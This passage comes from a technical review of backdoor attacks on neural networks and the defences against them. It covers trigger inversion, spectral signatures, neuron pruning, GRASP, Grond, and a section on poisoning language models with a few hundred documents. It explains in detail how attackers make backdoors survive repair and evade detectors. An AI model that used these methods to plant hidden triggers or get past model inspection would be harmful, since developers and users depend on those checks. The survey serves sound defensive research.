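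Detectability also varies a lot between attacks with similar success rates. On CIFAR-10, BadNets with correct labels needed 750 poisoned images to reach a success rate of 60%, and its detectability was 0.81. Ordinary BadNets reached 69% with 5 images, and its detectability was 0.56. If detectability depended only on the strength of the link, the two detectability scores should be close. The number of poisoned images, or the way the model learns the trigger from them, also seems to matter.

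Whether a poisoning attack can be both persistent and hard to detect also depends on the repair method. With 1% trusted data and the same 2-point budget, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation each left the computed trigger with a 95% success rate on CIFAR-10, and its detectability was 0.68. The attack would therefore be persistent and fairly hard to detect against a company that used either of these older methods. The trade-off appears on CIFAR-10 only because the new repair method removes almost everything.

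The detector also uses the repair method. If a backdoor survives the repair, its trigger also fools the repaired copy, which should lower the model's suspicion score. This bias should make persistent backdoors harder to detect, so their high detectability in CLIP is stronger evidence of a trade-off than it would be with an unbiased detector. The same bias may have helped the parameter-controlled backdoor evade detection. Lukas and Kerschbaum attribute its low detectability partly to its computed trigger, a kind their detector often misses. But they also designed the attack to defeat the repair that the detector relies on, so a detector that works differently might have caught it.

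### Strengthening a backdoor without adding poison

The argument assumes that a poisoning attacker strengthens a backdoor mainly by adding poison. Research on language models shows a less simple relation between the amount of poison and the strength of the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A larger training set therefore did not dilute the backdoor, and an attacker who assumed that a fixed percentage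 of the data must be poisoned would greatly overestimate the number of documents needed. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's image models, by contrast, 100 poisoned images had almost no effect on ImageNet, while 5 were enough for a fairly effective backdoor on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and its models had learned the task before they saw any poison.

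Souly and colleagues studied how backdoors fade, though they did not test whether detectors could recognise their models. They taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying how often poisoned examples appeared during training and how densely they were packed. In three of these arrangements, the attack success rate reached nearly 100%, then fell at different speeds when training continued on clean text. In one case it fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They draw no firm conclusion from three cases, but backdoors that looked equally strong before the clean training did not persist equally, so the initial success rate is a poor measure of the strength on which the argument depends. An attacker who poisons the data could not easily exploit these differences, because the developer usually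 decides the order of the training data.

Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The patch worked on only 9.8% of test images of these other digits, which had never carried it in training. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

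Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone are ambiguous. Every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in the data has both a patch and the label 7, so the network can attribute the label to the digits as well as to the patch. Clean images of the same digits settle the matter in favour of the patch. Clarke and colleagues express this idea in a simple regression model for their experiments with language models, where the strength of the learned backdoor is

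L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)).

The number of poisoned examples is n_p, and the number of clean ones is n_c. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger and the behaviour, and 0 if they are unrelated. The constant a measures how strongly training is biased against linking the behaviour to the task, and c measures the same for the trigger; a is much smaller than c. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Increasing them to 100,000 barely changes L, because the last term still equals 30. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples to the original 5,000 gives L ≈ 0.76.

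A real model with 8 billion parameters behaved much like this. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of the model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers in reply to requests that contained a certain name. They then trained the model on these poisoned lists. After training on 5,000 of them alone, the model never answered in German, and after training on 100,000, it did so for at most 4% of prompts with the name. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the 5,000 poisoned ones, the rate was 72%. The effect has limits, since the attack still needed about 500 poisoned examples, and a different model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

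This matters for the trade-off because ordinary training data already contain the contrasting examples. A developer who trains on road signs has thousands of stop signs without stickers, which help the model single out the sticker. Lukas and Kerschbaum kept the number of clean images fixed on each dataset and varied only the poison, so they could not separate the effect of the dose from the effect of the link's strength. Adding contrasting clean data to a fixed amount of poison would separate them. If detectors pick up the link's strength, the model should become easier to detect even though the dose has not changed. Clarke and colleagues did not test repair or detectors that examine finished models.

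### Choosing a better trigger

An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor by choosing the trigger well. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, built a common test platform for eight attacks and 14 defences. One of the attacks, input-model co-optimisation, adjusts the trigger and the model together, so that each makes the other more effective. Another, the latent backdoor, gives triggered images the same internal features as the attacker's class, where most attacks only aim for the right final answer. On CIFAR-10, these two attacks survived repair far better than three others:

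| Attack | Success after fine-tuning the whole model | Success after fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse anomaly index | Triggered images caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 30% | 10% | 3.08 | 7% |
| TrojanNN | 27% | 13% | 2.69 | 13% |
| Reflection | 12% | 11% | 2.48 | 34% |
| Latent backdoor | 95% | 72% | 2.12 | 91% |
| Co-optimisation | 89% | 73% | 1.66 | 99% |

Persistence does not always make a model easier to detect. The last two attacks are the most persistent but have the lowest anomaly indices, and the co-optimised backdoor falls below the flagging threshold of 2. Pang and colleagues suggest that this backdoor evades detection because adjusting the trigger reduces how much the model has to change. The accuracy budget does not explain the backdoor's persistence, since fine-pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

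STRIP detects these two backdoors from their inputs instead. It catches almost all of the triggered images, because the trigger still dominates when STRIP overlays other pictures. Another detector, ABS, searches for neurons that push the model towards one class, and it gave the co-optimised models an anomaly index of 3.15. Pang and colleagues evaded both detectors by adapting the attack to each. With a larger trigger, the adapted attack cut STRIP's detection rate for triggered images by more than 85 percentage points. Their results come from several sets of models, and the fine-tuning tests used a much fainter trigger than the detection tests, so the table's four measures do not all describe the same backdoor.

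These results do not directly contradict Lukas and Kerschbaum, because co-optimisation requires control of training and their claim concerns poisoning attackers. The nearest equivalent for a poisoning attacker is to compute a trigger on a separate model and then poison the data with it. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's ImageNet experiments, the better trigger helped with stealth but not with persistence. This attack had the lowest detectability, 0.55, but its success rate after repair was only 7%.

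### Making a strong backdoor harder to find

A backdoor can be reliable without tolerating much distortion of its trigger, and trigger inversion seems to depend on this tolerance. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues measure the tolerance as the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that stops it from working, averaged over many images. They planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 models and compared this tolerance with how well Neural Cleanse separated the models from clean ones. Differences in tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in detectability (r² = 0.60). This supports the idea that detectors respond to the model's sensitivity, though the figure is rough because it comes from only ten attacks.

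Trigger inversion starts from a random pattern and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction most increases the model's score for the chosen class. If many variants of the trigger work, they form a large region that the search can enter from many starting points, and further adjustments then lead to a working pattern. If only a nearly exact copy works, the search needs a lucky start and very small steps, and it will usually settle on some other pattern. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for functions of one variable made up of straight segments, a wider region around the best point makes the search more likely to reach it. Real networks have far more variables, so the proof only illustrates the idea.

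Their method, GRASP, lets a poisoning attacker narrow this region. Alongside the usual poisoned images, the attacker adds a few in which the trigger is slightly distorted and the label is correct. As in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the correctly labelled examples teach the model more precisely what the trigger is, so it responds to the exact trigger and ignores distorted versions. The total amount of poison hardly changes.

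For BadNets on CIFAR-10, GRASP lowered the detectability measured by Neural Cleanse from 0.80 to 0.55. Detectability also fell from 0.84 to 0.56 with TABOR and from 0.85 to 0.60 with K-arm, two related detectors. With the Pixel detector, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.80, so Pixel still recognised most of the models. Zhu and colleagues did not test calibrated trigger inversion, but it probably has the same weakness because it uses the same kind of search.

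A narrower backdoor might also be easier to repair, which would restore the trade-off. Zhu and colleagues tested this with DEFEAT, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, and allowed repair to lower clean accuracy by up to 5 points. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after fine-pruning was 81% without GRASP and 83% with it. After Neural Attention Distillation, it was 79% without GRASP and 80% with it. Persistence therefore stayed about the same while detectability fell, contrary to the expected trade-off. The fall in detectability was modest, between 0.03 and 0.08 on CIFAR-10 depending on the detector, but it occurred with all four detectors on all three image datasets, so it is unlikely to be chance. GRASP improved stealth much more for BadNets, but the main comparison of repair methods gives no figures for that attack.

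If the region is so narrow that the trigger becomes more delicate than the features of ordinary images, a defender can cancel the backdoor by adding random noise to the training data. With less extreme settings, GRASP backdoors survived this defence about as well as ordinary ones. When Zhu and colleagues changed the brightness of triggered images or compressed them, BadNets worked about equally well with and without GRASP. When they reduced the contrast, it worked better with GRASP.

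GRASP hides a backdoor from one kind of search but was not designed to remove the backdoor's traces from the weights. In tests with five detectors that look for such traces or for unusual internal features, backdoors were generally as easy to detect with GRASP as without it, or slightly harder. Other attacks try to reduce the traces in the weights. Grond, for example, spreads the backdoor over many neurons.

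## Spreading a backdoor over many neurons

A backdoor is easiest to find inside a network when it depends mainly on a few neurons, as it often does. For example, a sticker might make the network label a stop sign "speed limit". The sticker changes only a small part of the image but has to outweigh everything that makes the sign look like a stop sign, so some neurons must react very strongly to it. Training encourages these strong reactions because a sticker that always comes with the label "speed limit" predicts it better than most natural features do, and the network amplifies features that predict labels well. A defender can search for neurons that react too strongly, or for the unusual internal features they produce for images with the trigger. If an attacker spreads the same effect over many neurons, each changes less and is harder to pick out.

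### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a test for developers who train on data that an attacker may have poisoned. In a poisoned class, most images are genuine, and the rest carry the trigger and a false label. The network recognises the two groups by different features, so their average features differ. The test has six steps:

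1. The developer trains a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, she runs all the images through the network and records each image's features R(x_i) at a late layer.
3. She subtracts the class average R̄ from each list of features.
4. She finds the direction v along which the results vary most. In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has these results as its rows.
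5. She gives each image the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².
6. She removes the images with the highest scores, taking out one and a half times as many as she thinks the attacker could have poisoned. She then trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The fourth step works because two groups with distant averages stretch the data along the line between them. Suppose that a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, that Δ is the difference between the two averages, and that the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that if

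‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along v misplaces less than a fraction ε of the genuine images and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones. The less poison there is, the further apart the groups have to be.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, with a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In nine of the 16 main runs, the method removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within 1 percentage point of the rate in a network trained without poisoned images. The method did worst on the weakest backdoor, which had a success rate of 74%, and left 57 of its 250 poisoned images in the data. This fits the argument that strong backdoors are easier to detect. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class to increase the natural variation. It failed when they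 applied it to the pixels instead of the network's features, so the network's processing is what makes the poisoned images detectable.

The test misses some poisoning attacks. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones, yet for most pairs of classes none of the flagged images was poisoned. This happened even though the experimenters applied the test only to the poisoned class. The paper's explanation is that the network gave the poisoned images nearly the same features as genuine ones. Researchers still use and adapt the test, for example for models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). A company that downloads a finished model can't use the test because it has no poisoned images to compare with genuine ones.

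### Tests on single neurons

Such a company can examine the neurons instead. The pruning step of fine-pruning does this in a simple way, by deleting the neurons that respond least to clean images. In the original experiments by Liu and colleagues, the attack success rate dropped only after they had deleted 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Dormancy is therefore a poor sign that a particular neuron belongs to the backdoor, because most dormant neurons do nothing.

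A neuron's sensitivity to small changes in its weights and bias is a better guide to whether it carries the backdoor. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) slightly rescaled the weights and biases (constants added to each neuron's input) of all neurons, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model under changes of the same size, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's class, although no image carried the trigger. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron barely activates on clean images, but a small increase in its weights and bias can activate it.

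To repair a model, the defender gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. She chooses the masks that minimise

α · (error on clean images) + (1 − α) · (error on clean images under the worst rescaling),

where α sets the balance between accuracy and safety. She then deletes the neurons whose masks end up below a threshold. An 18-layer network has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images are enough to set the masks. In tests with six attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut attack success rates from 93% or more to 4% or less, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. For BadNets it fell by 3.5 points, which would exceed a budget of 2 points.

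If researchers know the trigger, they can measure each channel's role directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define the trigger-activated change of channel k as the average, over many images x, of

‖F_k(x) − F_k(x with trigger)‖,

where F_k is the channel's output. In a BadNets model, a few channels in some layers had extremely high values. A defender can't calculate this measure because she doesn't have the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute that she can read from the weights.

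Their substitute is based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A channel that turns a small sticker into a large response must have a high one. For channel k in layer l, the constant is at most

‖w_k‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_{l−1}).

Here w_k is the channel's own weights, and σ(W_i) is the largest factor by which layer i can stretch a vector. All channels in a layer share every factor except the first, so the defender only has to compare the channels' own weights. On CIFAR-10, she deletes any channel whose value is more than three standard deviations above its layer's average.

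This defense takes under three seconds on an ordinary processor and needs no images. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.7 points. In the same comparison, the average attack success rate after adversarial neuron pruning was 18.2%, mainly because pruning failed against a version of BadNets that sends each class to a different target.

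A cut-off set three standard deviations above the average can exclude at most a tenth of the values in any set, because a larger group of high values would raise both the average and the standard deviation. In a layer of 512 channels, the test can therefore delete at most 51. If a backdoor enlarged 60 channels equally, the test would delete none of them, however much it enlarged them. Neural Cleanse has a similar weakness when an attacker plants backdoors in many classes at once.

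### How much spreading hides

Suppose that a backdoor has to add 10 to the score for "speed limit", and that every neuron in the last layer has an output weight of 1. In one network, the trigger raises a single neuron's activation by 10. In another, it raises the activations of 100 neurons by 0.1 each. Both changes add 10 to the score, but they look different to a defender:

| | One neuron | 100 neurons | Reduction |
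|---|---|---|---|
| Total shift | 10 | 10 | None |
| Largest shift of any neuron | 10 | 0.1 | 100-fold |
| Length of the shift vector | 10 | √(100 × 0.1²) = 1 | 10-fold |

Spreading the shift evenly over n neurons makes the largest single shift n times smaller but the length of the shift vector only √n times smaller. A test that examines neurons one at a time depends on the largest shift, while the spectral test combines evidence from all neurons and depends on the vector's length. Spreading therefore protects the attacker less against the spectral test.

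The difference can determine whether the developer finds the poison. Suppose that each neuron's activation varies independently on genuine images with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a tenth of the class is poisoned. In the second network, the trigger shifts each neuron by just one standard deviation, which is hard to notice in isolation. Tran and colleagues show that the spectral test is certain to separate poisoned images from genuine ones if the overall shift is at least √(6 × 0.1²/0.1), or about 0.77. The shift vector here has a length of 1, so the guarantee holds. It ends only when the attacker uses 167 neurons or more, and the test may still work beyond that point.

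In real networks, unlike in the example, neurons vary together and have unequal output weights. The example also ignores every difference between triggered stop signs and genuine speed-limit signs except the shift the backdoor causes. An attacker can try to make the network give triggered images the same features as genuine images of the class they imitate. The spectral test would then find no difference between them, even if the trigger changed some neurons a great deal.

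### Earlier attempts to blend in

The first attack designed to survive pruning, described by Liu and colleagues in 2018, concentrates the backdoor instead of spreading it. It puts the model's normal behaviour and the backdoor in the same few neurons, between 3% and 15% of the last convolutional layer in their traffic-sign and speech models. The remaining neurons are decoys for the defender to prune. In speech recognition, pruning lowered clean accuracy by 4 points when used to weaken an ordinary backdoor, and by 55 points when used to weaken this one equally.

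Sharing neurons can make a backdoor more vulnerable to fine-tuning, because clean images activate the neurons that carry it. On traffic signs, the ordinary backdoor still succeeded 92% of the time after fine-tuning alone, compared with 42% for the pruning-aware one. In speech recognition, however, the pruning-aware backdoor had a slightly higher success rate, 52% against 44%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the success rates of both speech backdoors to 2% or less.

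Tan and Shokri (2019) argued in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* that detectors rely on differences between the features of clean and triggered images, so an attacker who controls training can penalise the model for any such difference. They trained a second network to tell the two kinds of image apart by their features, and trained the backdoored model to make it fail. The spectral test left between 0.6% and 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data when the model had an ordinary backdoor, but between 47% and 69% when the model had been trained to hide the difference. On CIFAR-10, removing the same number of images at random would have left about 54%, so the test did about as well as chance there. New models trained on the filtered data had attack success rates of about 90% or more.

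That comparison favours the attacker because Tan and Shokri scored the images with features from the attacker's own model. In the original procedure, the developer trains the first network herself, so an attacker who only supplies data has less direct control over its features.

The attack needed much longer training to resist pruning than to pass the spectral test. For the pruning test, Tan and Shokri gave the defender the real trigger and ranked neurons by how much it changed their average activation. Even after the longer training, pruning eventually removed the backdoor from a CIFAR-10 model, but only after clean accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

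A poisoning attacker can also make the features of poisoned images harder to distinguish from those of clean images. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that clean and poisoned images form separate groups under many earlier attacks, then built attacks that avoid this separation. These attacks weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's class, partly by including triggered images with correct labels, and vary the trigger so that poisoned images don't all resemble one another. They kept a high success rate and evaded detectors that rely on the separation. A defender may still find signs of the backdoor in the weights, so evading those detectors does not by itself protect it from repair.

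### Grond

Xu and colleagues tested this with 12 published attacks and 17 defences. Nine of the defences repair a model, five detect backdoors in finished models, two check individual inputs, and one searches the training data for poison. On CIFAR-10, they ran every attack against all nine repairs and counted an attack as defeated if its success rate fell below 60%. Every attack was defeated by at least one repair. Ten of the 12 also fail Lukas and Kerschbaum's stricter standard, because at least one repair reduced their success rates to 5% or less while lowering clean accuracy by under 2 points.

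The attacks were vulnerable to pruning because they concentrated the backdoor in a few channels. Xu and colleagues measured the trigger-activated change in each channel and found that even attacks with invisible triggers or well-hidden features had a few channels that reacted far more than the rest. For ten of the attacks, deleting these channels removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy high. Some nearly invisible triggers survived pruning less well than the crude BadNets patch. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network needs especially prominent internal features to react to such a small change in the image.

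Their own attack, Grond, tries to avoid such channels. It requires a supply-chain attacker. The trigger is a faint pattern that imitates features of the attacker's target class, so the network has little new to learn. During training, the attacker repeatedly runs an outlier test based on the Lipschitz bound and flattens the channels that stand out. This removes any backdoor that depends on a few strong channels, so the hidden behaviour spreads through the network instead.

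The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after repair. Every attack except DFBA, which edits the weights directly, poisoned 5% of the training data. AdvDoor used the same trigger and target class as Grond but no flattening. Adap-blend is one of the attacks by Qi and colleagues. Narcissus is a poisoning attack that leaves all labels correct.

| Attack | Average after four pruning repairs | Average after five fine-tuning repairs | Lowest after any repair |
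|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.9% | 29.8% | 1.1% |
| AdvDoor | 44.6% | 57.4% | 1.2% |
| Adap-blend | 66.1% | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | 84.5% | 64.2% | 24.0% |
| DFBA | 5.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| Grond | 91.7% | 93.4% | 80.1% |

FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that shrinks unusually large weights, weakened Grond more than any other repair did. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points, so Grond's persistence at a 2-point budget is at most 80.1%. When Grond poisoned only 0.5% of the training images, its success rate still averaged 86.6% after pruning and 84.8% after fine-tuning.

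Flattening seems to cause much of this persistence. On InceptionNeXt, a newer type of network, FT-SAM reduced the success rate to 2.4% when Xu and colleagues left flattening out, compared with 92.0% when they included it. The Lipschitz-based repair failed with or without flattening. Adding flattening to other attacks helped several of them, including BadNets and Narcissus, survive adversarial neuron pruning, but attacks that warp the image or give each image its own trigger gained little.

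The results also depend on the trigger. When random noise replaced the computed pattern, the attack success rate was only 1.3% even before repair. When the trigger was a small picture of a car, flattening protected the backdoor from the Lipschitz-based repair, but FT-SAM cut its success rate to between 7% and 31%.

Xu and colleagues also let the defender use the real trigger to find the channels that respond to it. Deleting those channels from a Grond model lowered clean accuracy along with attack success, which suggests that the model also uses them to process clean inputs. The pruning-aware attack also relied on such sharing, but in a small part of the network.

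### Where Grond does less well

Grond's advantage depends on the network and the data. Xu and colleagues tested three strong fine-tuning repairs on four other types of network, with triggers computed on either the same type or a different one. In five of these 24 tests, the repair brought the attack success rate below 25%, and in three of those five it lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. Four of the five involved a trigger computed on a different type of network, a mismatch that an attacker who controls training can usually avoid. The fifth involved a trigger computed on the same type.

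With large transformers, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 85% after every repair tested. However, none of these models exceeded 84% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the standard 18-layer network reached more than 93%. The result may therefore not apply to well-trained transformers.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Grond averaged 92.2% across three repairs. AdvDoor, which does no flattening, averaged 86.7% and never fell below the 60% line. The finding that every earlier attack fails against at least one repair therefore holds for CIFAR-10, where Xu and colleagues tried nine repairs, but not for the larger images, where they tried only three.

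Changing the labels also weakened the attack. When the poisoned images came from all classes and carried false labels, the success rate after FT-SAM was 0% with 5% of the data poisoned, 47% with 1% and 99% with 0.5%. Poisoning more data made the backdoor less persistent, the opposite of what Lukas and Kerschbaum found. The pattern may not be reliable, since the Lipschitz-based repair left success rates of 100%, 41% and 97% at the same three poisoning rates.

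The evidence for stealth is weaker than the evidence for persistence. Neural Cleanse and the related detector TABOR each flagged five of 20 Grond models trained with 5% poison. FeatureRE and Unicorn, which search for a wider range of triggers, flagged none. Xu and colleagues give no matching results for clean models, so it's unclear whether five out of 20 is better than chance.

IBD-PSC, which tests individual inputs, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.57 with 5% poison, but only 0.06 with 1% and 0.11 with 0.5%. An area of 0.06 means that the detector almost always gave triggered images lower suspicion scores than clean ones, so a defender who reversed the scores would have had an area of 0.94. Xu and colleagues count all three results as failures to detect the attack, but at the two lower doses, Grond's triggered images are easy to distinguish from clean ones by reversing the scores.

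A defender can also detect the attack from the training data. When 5% of the images were poisoned, the defence that searches training data found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. At 2.5%, it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220 clean images. A supply-chain attacker can keep the data private, so this matters mostly if a buyer insists on seeing it.

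Xu and colleagues did not try the spectral test on Grond. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, triggered images mix better with genuine images of the attacker's class when the model has been flattened. But such plots discard most of the features, and the spectral test is designed to find differences spread over many features. Tajalli and colleagues have since measured Grond's footprint directly.

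### Whether persistence and stealth are one property here

A defender who looks for outlying neurons, for example by calculating the Lipschitz bound for every channel, can delete the outliers or reject the model because of them. Flattening therefore helps the backdoor both survive repair and avoid detection. In this setting, persistence and stealth are nearly the same property, so the attacker doesn't have to trade one for the other. Adding poisoned images does involve a trade-off, because the stronger link that helps a backdoor survive repair also helps trigger inversion find it.

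Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used one such measurement to detect backdoors and repair networks. They work with filters, each a set of weights that produces one channel. In a clean model, larger filters tend to matter more for clean accuracy. A backdoor filter is often larger than its contribution to clean accuracy would suggest, because some of its weights serve only the trigger. Some filters support both the backdoor and clean accuracy, so deleting them weakens both.

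Some advanced attacks produce backdoor filters that are small and look like harmless, unused ones. To expose them, Li, Jiang and Yi train a copy of the model to do badly on clean images while keeping its weights small. This shrinks the clean filters faster than the backdoor filters, which then stand out. The detector compares the rank correlation between filter size and importance before and after this step, and flags the model if the correlation has weakened too much. The repair deletes filters that are too large for how useful they are, while protecting those that clean accuracy depends on.

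This method would be a good test of Grond, because it doesn't require the backdoor filters to be unusually large at the start. Xu and colleagues did not include it among the 17 defences they used, the newest of which date from 2024.

Against other defenses, persistence and stealth are again separate properties. Trigger inversion doesn't examine individual neurons, and a backdoor spread evenly over all of them could still respond to a wide range of patterns. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on finding outliers, so whether a backdoor survives it depends on how much training on clean images happens to disturb the relevant weights. A backdoor can also survive repair without being spread widely, as the parameter-controlled backdoor did while confined to a small random subset of the weights.

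The backdoor in DFBA, a data-free attack from 2024, is highly concentrated. As Xu and colleagues describe it, a supply-chain attacker edits a few weights in a finished model to create a path through a single neuron in each layer except the last. On CIFAR-10, three of the pruning repairs cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.03 points because the path does almost nothing for ordinary images.

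Yet two of the five fine-tuning repairs left DFBA's success rate at 100%, and a third left it at 58%. Fine-tuning can miss dormant neurons, but that can't fully explain these results, because plain fine-tuning reduced the rate to 10%. DFBA would seem extremely persistent to a company that relied on one of the failed repairs, even though pruning would remove it at once. Its clean accuracy before any repair was 89.0%, about 4 points below the lowest of the other 11 attacks, which might also make a careful buyer suspicious.

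Spreading a backdoor over many neurons as Grond does appears to require control of training. Xu and colleagues tried to get a similar effect by changing only the data, adding triggered images to the other classes so that the backdoor would rely less on a few strong channels. With many such images, the model hardly learned the backdoor. With very few, the attack success rate reached 91%, but Lipschitz-based repair cut it to 6%.

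## Whether a strongly implanted backdoor lowers clean accuracy

A backdoor can lower clean accuracy when the attacker plants it and again when the defender tries to remove it. Suppose a clean model would classify 95.0% of ordinary road signs correctly, the backdoored model classifies 94.9%, and repair lowers this to 91.0%. Planting the backdoor lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, and repair lowered it by another 3.9. Comparing only the repaired model with the clean one would show a loss of 4.0 points but not that repair caused almost all of it.

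Removing a backdoor may lower a model's clean accuracy much more than planting it did. When Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired CLIP, for example, its accuracy sometimes fell by 8 points, but that figure does not show how much accuracy CLIP lost when they planted the backdoors.

Developers can also lose clean accuracy by choosing training settings that make backdoors harder to learn. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) searched for such settings using a large patch that models learn more easily than any realistic trigger. With ordinary settings on CIFAR-10, 3 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough to bring the patch about halfway to its highest success rate. The settings they found raised the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs three- to fivefold and lowered clean accuracy slightly. Some of the techniques can also reduce accuracy on classes with few examples. These losses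 occur whether or not anyone has poisoned the data.

### Why planting a backdoor usually costs little

A large network can often learn a backdoor on top of its ordinary task without giving anything up. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, made this idea precise for tasks with two classes. Let h* be the classifier that labels every ordinary input correctly. A learner can memorise k separate sets of irrelevant inputs if, however one assigns a label to each set, the learner has some classifier available that

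- gives every input in each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which this is possible. It cannot exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is.

Manoj and Blum prove that a poisoning attacker can plant a reliable backdoor without harming clean accuracy if the capacity, counting only sets the attacker can produce by adding a trigger to ordinary inputs, is at least 1. If the capacity is 0, no attack meets their conditions. The number of poisoned examples that suffices grows with the VC dimension but not with the number of clean examples. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that larger training sets did not dilute a backdoor.

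The spare capacity comes from directions in which ordinary data do not vary. Suppose a classifier reduces each sign to two numbers. The first, x, is −1 for stop signs and +1 for speed limits. The second, y, is 0 for every ordinary sign, and a sticker raises it to 4. A clean classifier answers "speed limit" when x > 0, and a backdoored one when x + y/2 > 0. The two rules agree on every ordinary sign because y is 0, so the backdoor does not lower clean accuracy. For a stop sign with a sticker, x + y/2 = −1 + 2 = 1, so the backdoored classifier answers "speed limit". More generally, Manoj and Blum show that if inputs consist of d numbers but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has a memorisation capacity of at least d − s. With enough unused directions, even a randomly chosen trigger will probably work.

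The theory also includes a case with no spare capacity, in which ordinary data fill a whole convex region and the classifier's boundary must be straight and pass through a fixed point. Any change to the boundary then misclassifies some ordinary inputs. A backdoor therefore can't be planted without lowering clean accuracy, but an attacker who tolerates some errors on clean data might still plant one. The theory also assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training data. These assumptions hold only roughly for real networks.

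Real data rarely leave a direction completely unused, so the distance between triggered and ordinary inputs also matters. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* that, in an effective attack, the added data hardly change a model's predictions on the original data if the two lie far apart. They derived this from kernel methods, which predict an input's label largely from nearby training examples, and tested it on image networks. If an example's influence falls with distance as exp(−distance²/2), a poisoned image's influence is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.0003 at distance 4. Ordinary signs almost never carry the sticker, so the false labels barely affect how the model classifies them.

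The two-number classifier shows the same effect if y varies on ordinary signs. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary lies halfway between ordinary and stickered stop signs:

| How much the sticker raises y | Ordinary signs misclassified | Stickered stop signs that fail to trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

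A more distinctive sticker makes the backdoor both more reliable and cheaper. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion for a wide range of learning methods. They prove that, for a sufficiently large trigger,

clean error ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C · (t/(1 − ρ))^a.

Here ρ is the poisoned share of the training data and R is the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned inputs. The term t measures how often ordinary inputs differ from their class average by more than a quarter of the trigger's size in the trigger's direction. The constants C and a depend on the error measure. The bound on triggered inputs is the same with ρ in place of 1 − ρ.

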